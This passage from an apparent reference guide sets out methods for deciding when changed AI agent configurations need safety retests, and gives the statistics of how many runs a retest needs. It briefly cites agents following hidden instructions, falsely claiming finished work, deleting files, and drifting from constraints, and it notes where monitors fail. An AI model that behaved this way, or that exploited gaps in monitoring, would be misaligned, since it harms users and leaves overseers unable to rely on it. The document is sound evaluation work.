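In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. If the table requires a retest, the company may keep running the system until a deadline, but it may not use the old result to justify giving the system more authority. A result with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a company that doesn't record dependencies has to test more. Srivastava offers the table as illustrative defaults and acknowledges that nobody has validated it.

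Someone still has to decide whether a change is a patch or a major change, and for a language model the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. xAI blamed three lines of instructions for Grok's antisemitic replies. An edit that small could easily be classed as a patch, which under these defaults would need at most human review.

Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem for some changes by listing kinds of change that would ordinarily void a result, whatever their size. These include a new area of use, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and new ways for agents to delegate to one another. An auditor can check all of these by reading the agent's permissions and settings. But the list also includes a change to the model or harness "that can alter tested behavior", and nobody can tell from the settings whether a new harness will alter it. Lists therefore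 work fairly well for identifying changes in what a model is allowed to do, but badly for changes in how it tends to behave.

The other weakness is that companies classify their own changes, and under the EU code, classifying a new browser tool as material can delay its launch by about a month. Srivastava suggests that where the possible consequences are serious, the person who approves a system should be neither its evaluator nor its business owner. That helps, although all three may still work for the same company.

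### Retest at fixed intervals

Retesting on a schedule removes the need to classify changes, and it can reveal changes that nobody recorded. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent through a long evaluation program and found that its performance also changed outside the recorded production releases. A company that retested only after its own releases would have missed those shifts. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues mention a strict version in which a test result lapses every N days unless the company renews it with fresh information. Under the other rules, a result stays valid until the company acts to invalidate it.

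The main objection to a fixed schedule is delay. If changes arrive at random, a six-month schedule leaves a harmful one in use for three months on average. Grok's instructions caused their damage in 16 hours. Testing more often reduces the delay but costs more. It can also lower the quality of each test, which is why Anthropic lengthened its interval in 2024. A fixed schedule also uses testing effort on products that have not changed, which leaves less for products that have just gained new powers.

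A change in results between two scheduled tests is also hard to interpret, because the tasks or the people scoring them may have changed too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared agents with and without a saved memory on a stream of emails. The measured risk rose over time for both, so the emails had become harder and the memory had not caused the increase. *Reliability of AI Agents* followed a deployed agent and found that changes in who did the scoring had hidden a real improvement. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of old tasks and a fresh set, which helps separate the effect of the configuration from the effect of new tasks.

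### Retest when a measured effect passes a cut-off

A developer could also run the old and new configurations side by side and treat the change as material if the misbehavior rate rises by more than δ. This rule depends on how the change affected this model, so it doesn't matter if the same scaffold made another model safer. It also leaves little room for argument, provided the developer fixed δ beforehand.

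A cut-off on the average can still miss a change. As *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) points out, a new configuration can lose cases that the old one handled successfully and gain others. *RADE* uses a simple statistic to expose this. It sorts every response into an outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or taking an action, and calculates

D = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

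The requests that count toward D are the ones to inspect, even if the misbehavior rate has not changed. An update may change outcomes for the better, so a high D is not in itself a failure.

The larger problem is that a developer has to run the retest to find out whether the rule requires one, because it can only show that an effect is smaller than δ by measuring the effect precisely.

### Breaking the circle with a screening test

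The other rules become circular in the same way whenever they depend on the word "material". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls a change to an agent "authority-material" if re-evaluation alters what the agent may do, so nobody can apply the label until the re-evaluation is over. The paper's prototype starts with a rough filter that traces which permissions depend on the changed component, and it looks further only at those. For a language model, such a filter can rule out changes to components that never reach the model's input, but little else, since any text in the context may influence any output.

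A developer can decide whether a change justifies a full retest without first knowing whether the change is material. Some facts about the change, such as whether it adds a payment tool, are available without running the model. If those facts don't settle the question, a screening test can look for signs that the misbehavior rate has shifted without measuring the new rate exactly.

A small screening test is more useful if it uses difficult tasks on which the model already misbehaves fairly often. On ordinary tasks misbehavior is so rare that a small sample usually contains none, before or after the change. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.3% of ordinary tasks and a change doubles the odds. The developer would need roughly 6,000 episodes in each configuration for an 80% chance of detecting this. On difficult tasks where the old configuration misbehaves 20% of the time, the same doubling of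 the odds raises the rate to 33%, and the developer would need only about 130 episodes in each configuration. Counting attempts at misbehavior as well as successes also gives a small test more data.

This shortcut assumes that if a change raises the misbehavior rate on difficult tasks, it also raises the rate on ordinary ones. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that results from reworked settings may not transfer to real use, and that applies here too. A bad screening result is a good reason to run a full retest, but a good result is weaker evidence that the new rate is acceptable.

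### What a screening test can miss

Whether a configuration change appears to matter depends heavily on the kind of request used to test it. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a scaffold could pass a test with direct requests and fail under an adaptive attack. Putting GPT-5.6-Luna inside ChemToolAgent lowered its compliance with requests reworded in the past tense by 16 percentage points, but made it far more compliant under adaptive attack. Someone who tested the change only with past-tense requests would have mistaken the scaffold for an improvement.

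A developer can save money by running fewer episodes, but it should be wary of using a cheaper grader. Gringras used a language model to judge the answers and found that a classifier that looks for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. The D statistic also misses changes within an outcome type. If both versions answer a medical question but only the new one gives a dangerous answer, D doesn't change, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well.

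A screening test can detect only the problems its cases cover. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard for agents that rewrite their own rules. After an update, the guard replays every stored test case and rejects the result if any single case gets worse by a set amount, even if other cases improve. But the paper notes that the guard detects only regressions that show up in the stored cases, and that its scores measure task performance, not safety.

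Finally, a screening test compares two configurations, so it works only if the old one was capable of the behavior being tested. The bookkeeping assistant without its payment tool, for example, has no useful baseline rate. A screening test can also miss slow effects, because an hour of testing can't show what an assistant's memory will contain after three months. In both cases, the developer should skip the screening test and run the full one.

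### A procedure for sorting changes

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis and draws on the rules above. No regulator or developer has adopted it, and nobody has tested it. It covers changes that leave the model's weights the same, since new weights need a full test anyway. The developer answers four questions about each change, and the strictest answer decides what happens.

| Question | No test | Screening test | Full retest |
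|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change add access or more harmful actions? | It adds neither | It adds a tool that only reads, or whose effects the software can undo automatically | It adds an action that people can undo only with effort or not at all, or access to money or private data that the tested configuration lacked |
| Does it lengthen unsupervised work? | Runs stay within the tested length | Runs get longer, but k × U stays below L | k × U reaches L |
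| Does it weaken a safeguard? | The safeguards behind the old result still work as they did in the test | It rewords a safety instruction | It removes or loosens a limit, approval step or monitor that the old result relied on |
| Does it take inputs or settings outside the tested range? | The model reads the same kinds of text, at settings that the developer has tested | It changes the wording of instructions, or uses an untested value of a setting | It adds a new kind of source, such as text that strangers can write |

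The first row follows the advice in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* to release changes more cautiously for high-impact tools than for read-only assistants. A developer can sort actions by reversibility using Srivastava's four classes: no outside effect, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or compensation, and irreversible.

In the second row, U is the tested bound, L is the red line, and k is how many times longer the new runs are than the tested ones. If every step carries the same small risk, a run that is k times longer has a misbehavior rate of at most about k × U. With a bound of 0.3% and a red line of 1%, the developer could make runs a little more than three times as long before it needed a full retest. Because the risk per step may also grow during a run, a smaller increase still needs a screening test, which should include runs of the new length.

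The third row needs care because a change can weaken a safeguard without altering it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that developers design controls around the capabilities they have assessed, so they need to check the controls again after changing the model, its tools or its environment. For example, a block on certain shell commands may stop an agent that has only a shell, but fail once the agent has a second tool that can do the same thing. If the developer switched a safeguard off during the original test, removing it from the product does not invalidate the old result.

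Adding a safeguard also counts as a change. Srivastava argues that every improvement is a new claim that needs its own evidence. If the safeguard works outside the model and can only block actions, the old result probably still holds, and the developer needs new tests only if it wants to claim a lower rate. A safeguard added as a line in the system prompt changes the model's input, so it needs a screening test like any other edit.

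If nobody knows the answer to a question, the developer assumes the worst possible answer, as Srivastava does with unlisted dependencies. The developer sets the pass mark for a screening test before running it and does a full retest if the change fails. If the change passes, the developer can release it to a small share of users first and reverse it automatically if monitored violations rise, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends for updates in general.

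This procedure requires at least a screening test for almost every change to instructions, tools or orchestration, so it keeps most of the protection of the strictest rule with less testing. It also relies less on the company's honesty than a judgment about materiality does, because most of the answers are facts about the product, such as its list of permissions or its longest permitted run, that an auditor can check a year later.

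### Four cases

Suppose a company tested an assistant that can search the company's own documents. The assistant has a 200,000-token context, uses medium reasoning and works for at most 50 steps without supervision. The tested bound on its misbehavior rate is 0.3%, and the red line is 1%.

The company first considers adding a browser that can submit forms. Hsu and colleagues define twelve classes of action, with reading at the bottom, contacting an outside party seventh and moving funds ninth. A form could do any of these, and the company can't retract it once it is sent. The browser also feeds the assistant text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. For both reasons, the company runs a full retest before launch, with a new definition of misbehavior that covers unauthorized submissions, unless it tested the assistant with this browser before its first release.

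The company might prefer to launch the browser sooner and have users confirm each form. This reduces the danger only if users read the forms. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting incorrect proposals among the real ones, stopping them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would classify the agent as handling the whole task alone if approval records show that people accept everything by reflex, even if the settings require confirmation. The confirmation step therefore needs its own test, though this may take less work than the full retest.

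Next, the company raises the context limit from 200,000 to 1 million tokens. Whether this change is material depends on how people will use the extra space. If they paste in longer documents and ask one question, the change only moves a setting to an untested value, and a screening test is enough. The shifts in refusal rates that Hadeliya and colleagues found with longer contexts were often tens of percentage points, which a small test can detect. The company should test several lengths between the old limit and the new one, because one of their models refused most often at an intermediate length. It should also include harmless tasks, since a model that can no longer do anything at 1 million tokens will appear safe.

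If the assistant is an agent that works until its context is full, the longer context might let it run for 250 steps instead of 50. Then k is 5, k × U is 1.5%, and the company needs a full retest. It could avoid the full retest by capping runs at 50 steps when it raises the context limit.

Raising the default reasoning level from medium to high gives the assistant no new access or source of text. If the company has already tested the assistant at high, the company doesn't need to run new test episodes, but it does need to recalculate its average misbehavior rate, because the assistant will now do more of its work at that level.

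If the company has never tested the model at high reasoning, it should run a screening test, because it can't predict whether the change will make misbehavior more or less common. Gringras cites a study in which longer chains of reasoning reduced safety in 13 models, while Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning made two OpenAI models harder to attack. The test should let the assistant take as many steps as it does in normal use at high reasoning, and the company should record the number. An agent that used to stop after 10 steps may now take 40 without reaching its 50-step limit. If the original test consisted mostly of runs of about 10 steps, the company should also treat the change as an increase in the length of unsupervised work.

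In the last case, a customer moves the assistant to a third-party agent framework with persistent memory, which saves notes from one session and feeds them into later ones. The framework may have looser permissions than the original product and let the assistant work for longer. Even if the customer matches the original settings, memory adds a new source of text, which may include sentences from a stranger's email. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that an assistant can later treat a passing remark in a saved note as established knowledge, and recommends treating memory as a safety boundary with its own controls. This change therefore needs a full retest.

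Memory can cause problems even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave a coding agent strategies it had distilled from earlier experience and changed nothing else. With the largest Qwen3-Coder model, refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With another memory system, every model had an unsafe rate of zero until it received a memory. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed accurate and misleading memories and also found substantially less safe behavior. Fixed warnings in the prompt did not adequately prevent this. These are laboratory results, and they do not establish how common such failures are in products.

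A retest of this framework with an empty memory would measure the misbehavior rate only for the customer's first day. The tester should fill the memory with a realistic few months of notes and run a copy without memory on the same tasks to isolate the effect of the notes. The customer can limit later changes by capping the size of the memory or clearing it regularly. Otherwise the configuration keeps changing without anyone editing it, and only a scheduled retest will account for those changes.

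If the customer switched the memory off and kept the same tools, permissions and time limits, the procedure would require only a screening test. Bai and colleagues found that the rate at which GLM-5.2 followed hidden instructions differed by more than 40 percentage points between two frameworks, and a small test that included hidden instructions would have revealed a gap that large. Under the EU code's preamble, the developer is expected to consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the other software into which people may build its model. For a popular framework, the developer could run these tests once and publish the results, so that each customer has something to start from.

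### Small changes that add up

A company can follow the procedure correctly for every change and still exceed its red line. Suppose it raises the assistant's step limit from 50 to 80, then to 120, then to 180. Each increase is at most 1.6-fold over the previous limit, so k × U stays below 0.5% and the company never needs more than a screening test. But the final limit is 3.6 times the tested limit of 50, so k is 3.6 and k × U is about 1.1%, which calls for a full retest. The company should therefore answer all four questions by comparing the new configuration with the last one that had a full test.

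Measurements can also miss changes that accumulate. *RADE* calculates D between consecutive versions. If ten updates in a row each change the outcome of 2% of requests, the latest version may differ from the tested one on as many as 20% of them, though each comparison shows only 2%. Srivastava's table also misses accumulated change, because it counts any number of patches to a component of only "relevant" importance as "no effect". He acknowledges this and recommends that each organization set a limit on total change.

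Changes that pass separately can also fail together, so a test has to run the current configuration with every accepted change in place. This is why the guard in *Self-Healing Harness* replays its cases under all the active rules at once. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how a series of updates to a self-improving agent can weaken a previously reliable constraint while the agent gets better at its tasks, so a product can seem to be improving throughout. The paper cautions that some of the observations it discusses do not by themselves establish drift across updates.

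Comparing every new configuration with one fixed baseline solves most of this. An increase too small for the screening test to detect still counts in the next comparison, so small increases add up until the test can detect them. But a developer can't keep one baseline forever, because tools disappear, services shut down, and old tasks stop resembling what people do with the product. Each time the developer adopts a new baseline, the drift so far becomes part of it, as happened with the chain of artificial hips.

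*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a way to limit this. Before a new baseline replaces the old one, the developer runs a "bridge test" that compares the two directly on the same measure and the same kinds of task, with fresh test cases. Each replacement has a tolerance ρ, the largest worsening that the bridge test may accept. Updates made under the current baseline have a tolerance ε. After K replacements, the worsening relative to the original is at most

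ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K + ε

The paper proves this for losses of capability, and the same sum works for a misbehavior rate. The assistant with a tested bound of 0.3% and a red line of 1% has 0.7 percentage points of room. If the company allows 0.1 points for each new baseline and 0.2 points for updates, it can replace the baseline five times. A sixth replacement would need a new full test that shows directly that the rate is below the red line.

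The sum holds only if the developer tested every change that reached users. The agent in *Reliability of AI Agents* behaved differently at times when the company had recorded no release, and a developer won't ask the procedure's first question about a change that nobody recorded.

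## How would anyone notice that the configuration has changed?

Nobody can see every change, and each party sees a different part of the configuration. An outside evaluator, such as a university lab, usually sees only the model's answers to the requests it sends through the API (application programming interface).

| Source of drift | Developer | Business building on the model | User | Outside evaluator |
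|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer changes its own product | Knows | Learns from announcements | Sees the settings on screen, but rarely the system prompt | Has to test the product itself |
| Defaults or serving change without an announcement | May not know, if the cause is a bug | Can compare new answers with old ones | Notices odd behavior | Can compare answers through the API |
| A business switches framework or adds tools | Receives the requests, unless the business runs the model itself | Knows | Seldom finds out | Needs the business's help |
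| A user connects an account or installs a skill | Knows only what passes through its servers | Knows only if it keeps logs | Knows, but may not realize that it matters | Sees nothing |

### Different behavior under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. Asked whether a number was prime and told to think step by step, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it had stopped writing out its reasoning. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

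In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself called it very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining, although some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting worse. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. A test on 500 composite numbers showed that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and was equally bad at the task both times. The study had also marked code as a failure if the model surrounded it with explanatory text, without checking whether the code was correct.

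A later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found the drop from 84.0% to 51.1%. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of composites. The critics had removed numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5, and GPT-4 handled such numbers correctly in March. Both sides agree that the model's behavior changed a great deal. The critics mainly argued that a change in behavior doesn't show a loss of capability, but that matters little here because a misbehavior rate measures behavior.

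The study didn't catch a secret change, however, because the two versions were openly different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to monitoring. It asked ChatGPT the same questions every day and every month, and found mostly small shifts, under 5%, on common benchmarks.

### Detecting a change through an API

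Repeating a benchmark every hour is expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. Some services return, along with the text, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave its likeliest tokens. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply and record these figures. They do this ten times, and ten times again later. For each token they average the figures in each batch (ā₁ and ā₂) and calculate

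S = the average over all tokens of |ā₁ − ā₂|

The figures vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because each request shares a server with other traffic. The researchers shuffle the 20 results into two random groups many times and count how often the gap between them is at least as large as S. If that rarely happens, they conclude that the model or the way the provider serves it has changed.

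OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers, and only 23% of its reachable endpoints (each one model served by one provider) return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that doesn't need them. It sets the temperature, a sampling setting, to its minimum, so that the system should always pick the most probable token. To find prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, it tries many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears.

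Three samples of one tied prompt aren't enough to show a change. If the two tied outputs are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The researchers use five such prompts, and all five would give three matching samples by chance only about once in 1,000 tries.

Both studies tested their methods on deliberately altered copies of small open models. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than it rates an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

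| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Tracking token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT, which needs only the text | 0.9 | $2.20 |

B3IT's score comes from a wider set of models and alterations, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other three. On that wider set, the best competing text-only method scored 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

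Hourly tracking of 189 live endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. xAI and Fireworks did not reply when asked to confirm changes, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. B3IT later found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of these was confirmed by Together AI's change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

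These checks are cheap enough for any business that depends on an API, but an alarm is only a reason to run a screening test. It doesn't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and neither study measured whether misbehavior rates had changed. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a harmless revision of how the service turned tokens into text.

The checks can also miss changes. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and its survey left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excludes the expensive flagship models. A provider could also recognize the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model. More importantly, the checks cover only the API. The 2026 changes to Claude Code were in the product built on top of it, and Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected, so neither method would have detected them.

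### What revealed past changes

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its products worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three serving bugs from that summer, and the 2026 account covers the changes to Claude Code.

| Change | Time in use | Why earlier checks missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a longer context (2025) | 30 days before the first fix | It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and the model often recovered from isolated mistakes |
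| A fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers (2025) | 8 days | Tests before deployment did not look for stray characters |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable token (2025) | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | It appeared only with certain server settings |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code (2026) | 34 days | Internal tests found only a slight loss of quality |
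| Repeated deletion of old reasoning (2026) | 15 days | It began only after an hour's idle time, and an unrelated experiment hid it from staff |
| A limit on message length in the system prompt (2026) | 4 days | The evaluations were too narrow |

User complaints led to the discovery of all six problems, but the company took weeks to act because it couldn't at first tell these complaints apart from the usual level. In 2025, its privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. On August 29, a routine adjustment to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting much worse, and the share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody connected them with the adjustment.

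Announcing the change didn't prevent the problem either. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside Claude Code and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default.

Some users can investigate on their own, because Claude Code keeps session files. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms it describes closely match hers. Few users have that many sessions or the skill to analyze them.

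OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation into similar complaints about the company's coding agent. The investigation found no single large cause, but it did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that a bug made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also growing long enough that the software summarized the conversation and restarted from the summary, and quality fell with each summary. Users were connecting more outside tools as well. The typical configuration had therefore changed without anyone at OpenAI deciding to change it, and this was visible only in the company's logs across many users.

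OpenAI also learned from user reports about a problem with the model's actions, not just the quality of its work. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could lose work if something interrupted it in between.

### Records that make a change visible

A business can protect itself from some changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated release by its full name. OpenAI also offers names that always point to its current model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026, developers reached the new version under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Daniel Vaughan's *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (2026), a blog post about Codex, advises against such names for production work and recommends dated ones such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23".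 It also notes that the header of each API response includes the name of the model that produced it.

Pinning a model version fixes the weights, but routing, hardware and token selection can still change, and all three of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 were of that kind. Pins also expire. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months in 2023. Once a business loses its old version, it can no longer run it side by side with the new one.

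The second half of the record covers everything around the weights. A developer or business can store the system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions, step limit, reasoning effort and framework version in one file, and have its software compute a short code from that file. Any edit produces a different code, so if every episode's log includes the code, an auditor can find the day the configuration changed. The record should also include the final text that reaches the model, since frameworks assemble it from many parts. OpenAI compared the raw tokens its servers had sent to the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the list of tools. They turned out to be harmless, but a list of settings would not have shown them.

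Outsiders need a public version of this record. The GPT-5.6 system card has a change log, and OpenAI marked a set of results on hidden instructions as added on August 3, 2026, almost four weeks after publication, so readers can separate what the company knew at launch from what it learned later. It's harder to trace a model's rate from one card to the next, because OpenAI takes its figures for older models from their latest versions and warns that its graders and test sets change. A different number for GPT-5.5 may therefore reflect a new model version or a new test. A log that dated each change to the system prompt, default effort and tools, and gave any test results, would be much more useful to an evaluator. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), on its public status page, has dated entries of this kind, but only for faults the company had already found.

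The developer also needs to know which framework is calling its model. OpenAI can trace a complaint about its own agent to the software version and exact hardware involved, but it has less information about third-party frameworks. A framework can include its name and version in each request, though these may be missing or false. The system prompt and tool descriptions often identify the framework anyway, because thousands of customers send the same text. A developer could count requests by framework each week and run a screening test when a new framework passes, say, 1% of traffic. This doesn't work if a business runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the developer never receives the requests.

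### Monitoring and incidents as triggers

Live monitoring can catch changes that nobody recorded, but only after some users have been harmed. Suppose an agent handles 100 jobs a day, and an unnoticed change raises its misbehavior rate from 0.3% to 1%, or from about two bad jobs a week to seven. At the old rate, the chance of seven or more bad jobs in a week is about 0.6%, so the company could reasonably raise the alarm after one such week. If people notice only one bad job in ten, collecting the same evidence takes ten weeks.

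Automatic monitors can check far more episodes than people can, but when a behavior is rare, their false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed real conversations and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 of the model's replies would break its harassment policy. It cautioned that its automatic labels may be imprecise for behaviors this rare. Suppose a monitor catches every violation but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It will flag about 109 replies in 100,000, of which about 9 are real violations. If the true rate doubles, the monitor will flag about 117, but chance alone can move the count by roughly 10 either way. The company would need millions of replies, or people to check the flagged ones, to be confident that the rate had changed.

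Users also complain mostly about failures they can see. They noticed Claude Code's forgetfulness because it made their code worse. Someone who wants help with fraud is unlikely to complain when a model becomes more willing to give it. An agent that convincingly but falsely claims to have finished its work may draw no complaint for months. Even a monitor that reads every action can miss a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps, as OpenAI learned from the long-running model it paused.

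Developers can rely less on users to notice changes by testing the live product continuously, as Anthropic promised to do after the 2025 bugs. A developer that sent its product about 20 of the difficult screening tasks every day would have, after a week, the roughly 130 episodes needed to detect a doubling of the odds from 20%, whether or not anyone had recorded a change. The tests should go through the same software, servers and settings that customers use. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that their staff had been using different setups from customers, and both moved more staff onto the public version.

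Releasing a change to a small group first doesn't always help. Anthropic did this before the 2025 bugs and still missed them, so it now plans to wait longer and run more evaluations when a change to Claude Code might lower quality. Detecting a rare misbehavior may also require a larger group. If the misbehavior occurs in 0.3% of jobs, there is a 41% chance that it won't appear in the first 300.

An incident is the slowest trigger, but it shows exactly which behavior to test for. The developer should first recover the configuration that was running at the time, because a retest of the current version may find nothing. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and a single clean replay would have been weak evidence that the fault was gone. Failures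 elsewhere can matter too, as the EU code recognizes, so a business that learns of a failure in another company's agent should check whether that agent has the same framework, tools and permissions as its own.

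## How many runs does a retest need, and how can it be made cheaper?

Once a developer knows that a retest is due, it has to decide how many episodes to run. The number depends mostly on how rare the misbehavior is and on what the developer wants to know:

- Is the new rate below the red line?
- Is the new rate higher than the old one?
- Is the new rate higher by no more than a stated margin?

A result can answer one of these questions without answering the other two. For the same rare behavior, one question may take about 16 times as many runs to answer as another.

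### Showing that a rate is below the red line

This test needs only the new configuration. It uses the same reasoning as the earlier example, in which 300 clean episodes put the rate below 1%. A clean result should have at most a 5% chance if the rate is at or above the red line L, so the number of runs n must satisfy

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L) ≈ 3 / L

A red line of 1% requires 299 clean runs, and one of 0.1% requires 2,995. Many published tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that misbehaves 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a clean result supports only the claim that the rate is below 0.57%.

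A test that allows no failures will also reject many acceptable models. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the red line, would complete 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 19,500 runs and could allow up to 12 failures. The developer must choose this plan before testing starts. A developer that plans for zero failures, sees one and then keeps adding runs until the total looks acceptable has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad model.

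These figures also assume that the runs are independent. Test sets often contain many variations of one template, or repeat each task several times, and such runs tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. If a developer runs 120 tasks 25 times each and ρ is 0.1, its 3,000 runs are worth about 880 independent ones, and a clean result rules out rates above roughly 0.34%, not 0.1%. Kaur calls this adjustment a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups when they matter.

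It also matters whether the developer counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a problem with 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. A reader can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were bad, although that is the rate users would experience.

### Detecting a rise

To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁, the developer needs this many runs in each configuration:

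n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs per configuration, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. At $2 an episode, the second test would cost $94,000 across both configurations. It needs so many runs because misbehavior is rare in both configurations, and even 23,500 runs of each would produce only about 24 bad episodes in one and 47 in the other. A one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, needs about a fifth fewer runs.

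Developers can easily misread a smaller test as showing that a change had no effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 3,000 episodes before a change and 6 of 3,000 afterward. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.1 percentage points to a rise of about 0.3, so the true rate may have quadrupled. A test of this size would miss a real doubling from 0.1% about five times out of six. Running fewer episodes makes a falsely reassuring result even more likely, and a developer that ran only 50 in each configuration would almost never find a significant difference.

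### Showing that a rate has risen by no more than a margin

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new configuration is unacceptably worse, and the data must show otherwise. Drug researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, and the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) explains when drug companies may rely on them.

The developer first chooses the non-inferiority margin δ, the largest worsening that the retest may leave unexcused. It then runs n episodes in each configuration and measures the old rate r₀ and the new rate r₁. The new configuration passes if

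r₁ − r₀ + 1.96 × √[r₀(1 − r₀)/n + r₁(1 − r₁)/n] < δ

The left side is the top of the 95% confidence interval for the rise. In the example with 3 and 6 bad episodes, it is about 0.3 percentage points, so the change would pass with a margin of 0.5 points and fail with a margin of 0.2. With so few bad episodes, the developer should use an exact method instead of this approximation, but the logic is the same. A tiny test now fails because its interval is wide. Gringras used a two-sided version, with a 2-point margin in each direction, to compare scaffolds.

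The European Medicines Agency requires drug companies to set the margin in advance and justify it on clinical and statistical grounds, but gives no rule that covers every case. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is meant to replace its older advice, and the public consultation ended in May 2026. An AI developer with a red line has an easier starting point, because the tested bound plus the margin must not exceed that line.

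The margin has a large effect on the cost. If the true rate p has not changed, an 80% chance of passing takes about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

runs in each configuration, so halving the margin quadruples the number. Take a model with a true rate of 0.3% and a red line of 1%. With a margin of 0.7 points, which uses all the room below the red line, the developer needs about 1,000 runs per configuration. If it borrowed the nuclear industry's rule for radiation doses and allowed only a tenth of that room, it would need about 96,000.

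The table compares the three tests at different rates. The last column covers the case where the change had no effect and the margin equals the old rate.

| Rate | Clean runs that rule out a higher rate | Runs per configuration to detect a doubling | Runs per configuration to show that the rate has not doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 200 | 140 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,300 | 1,600 |
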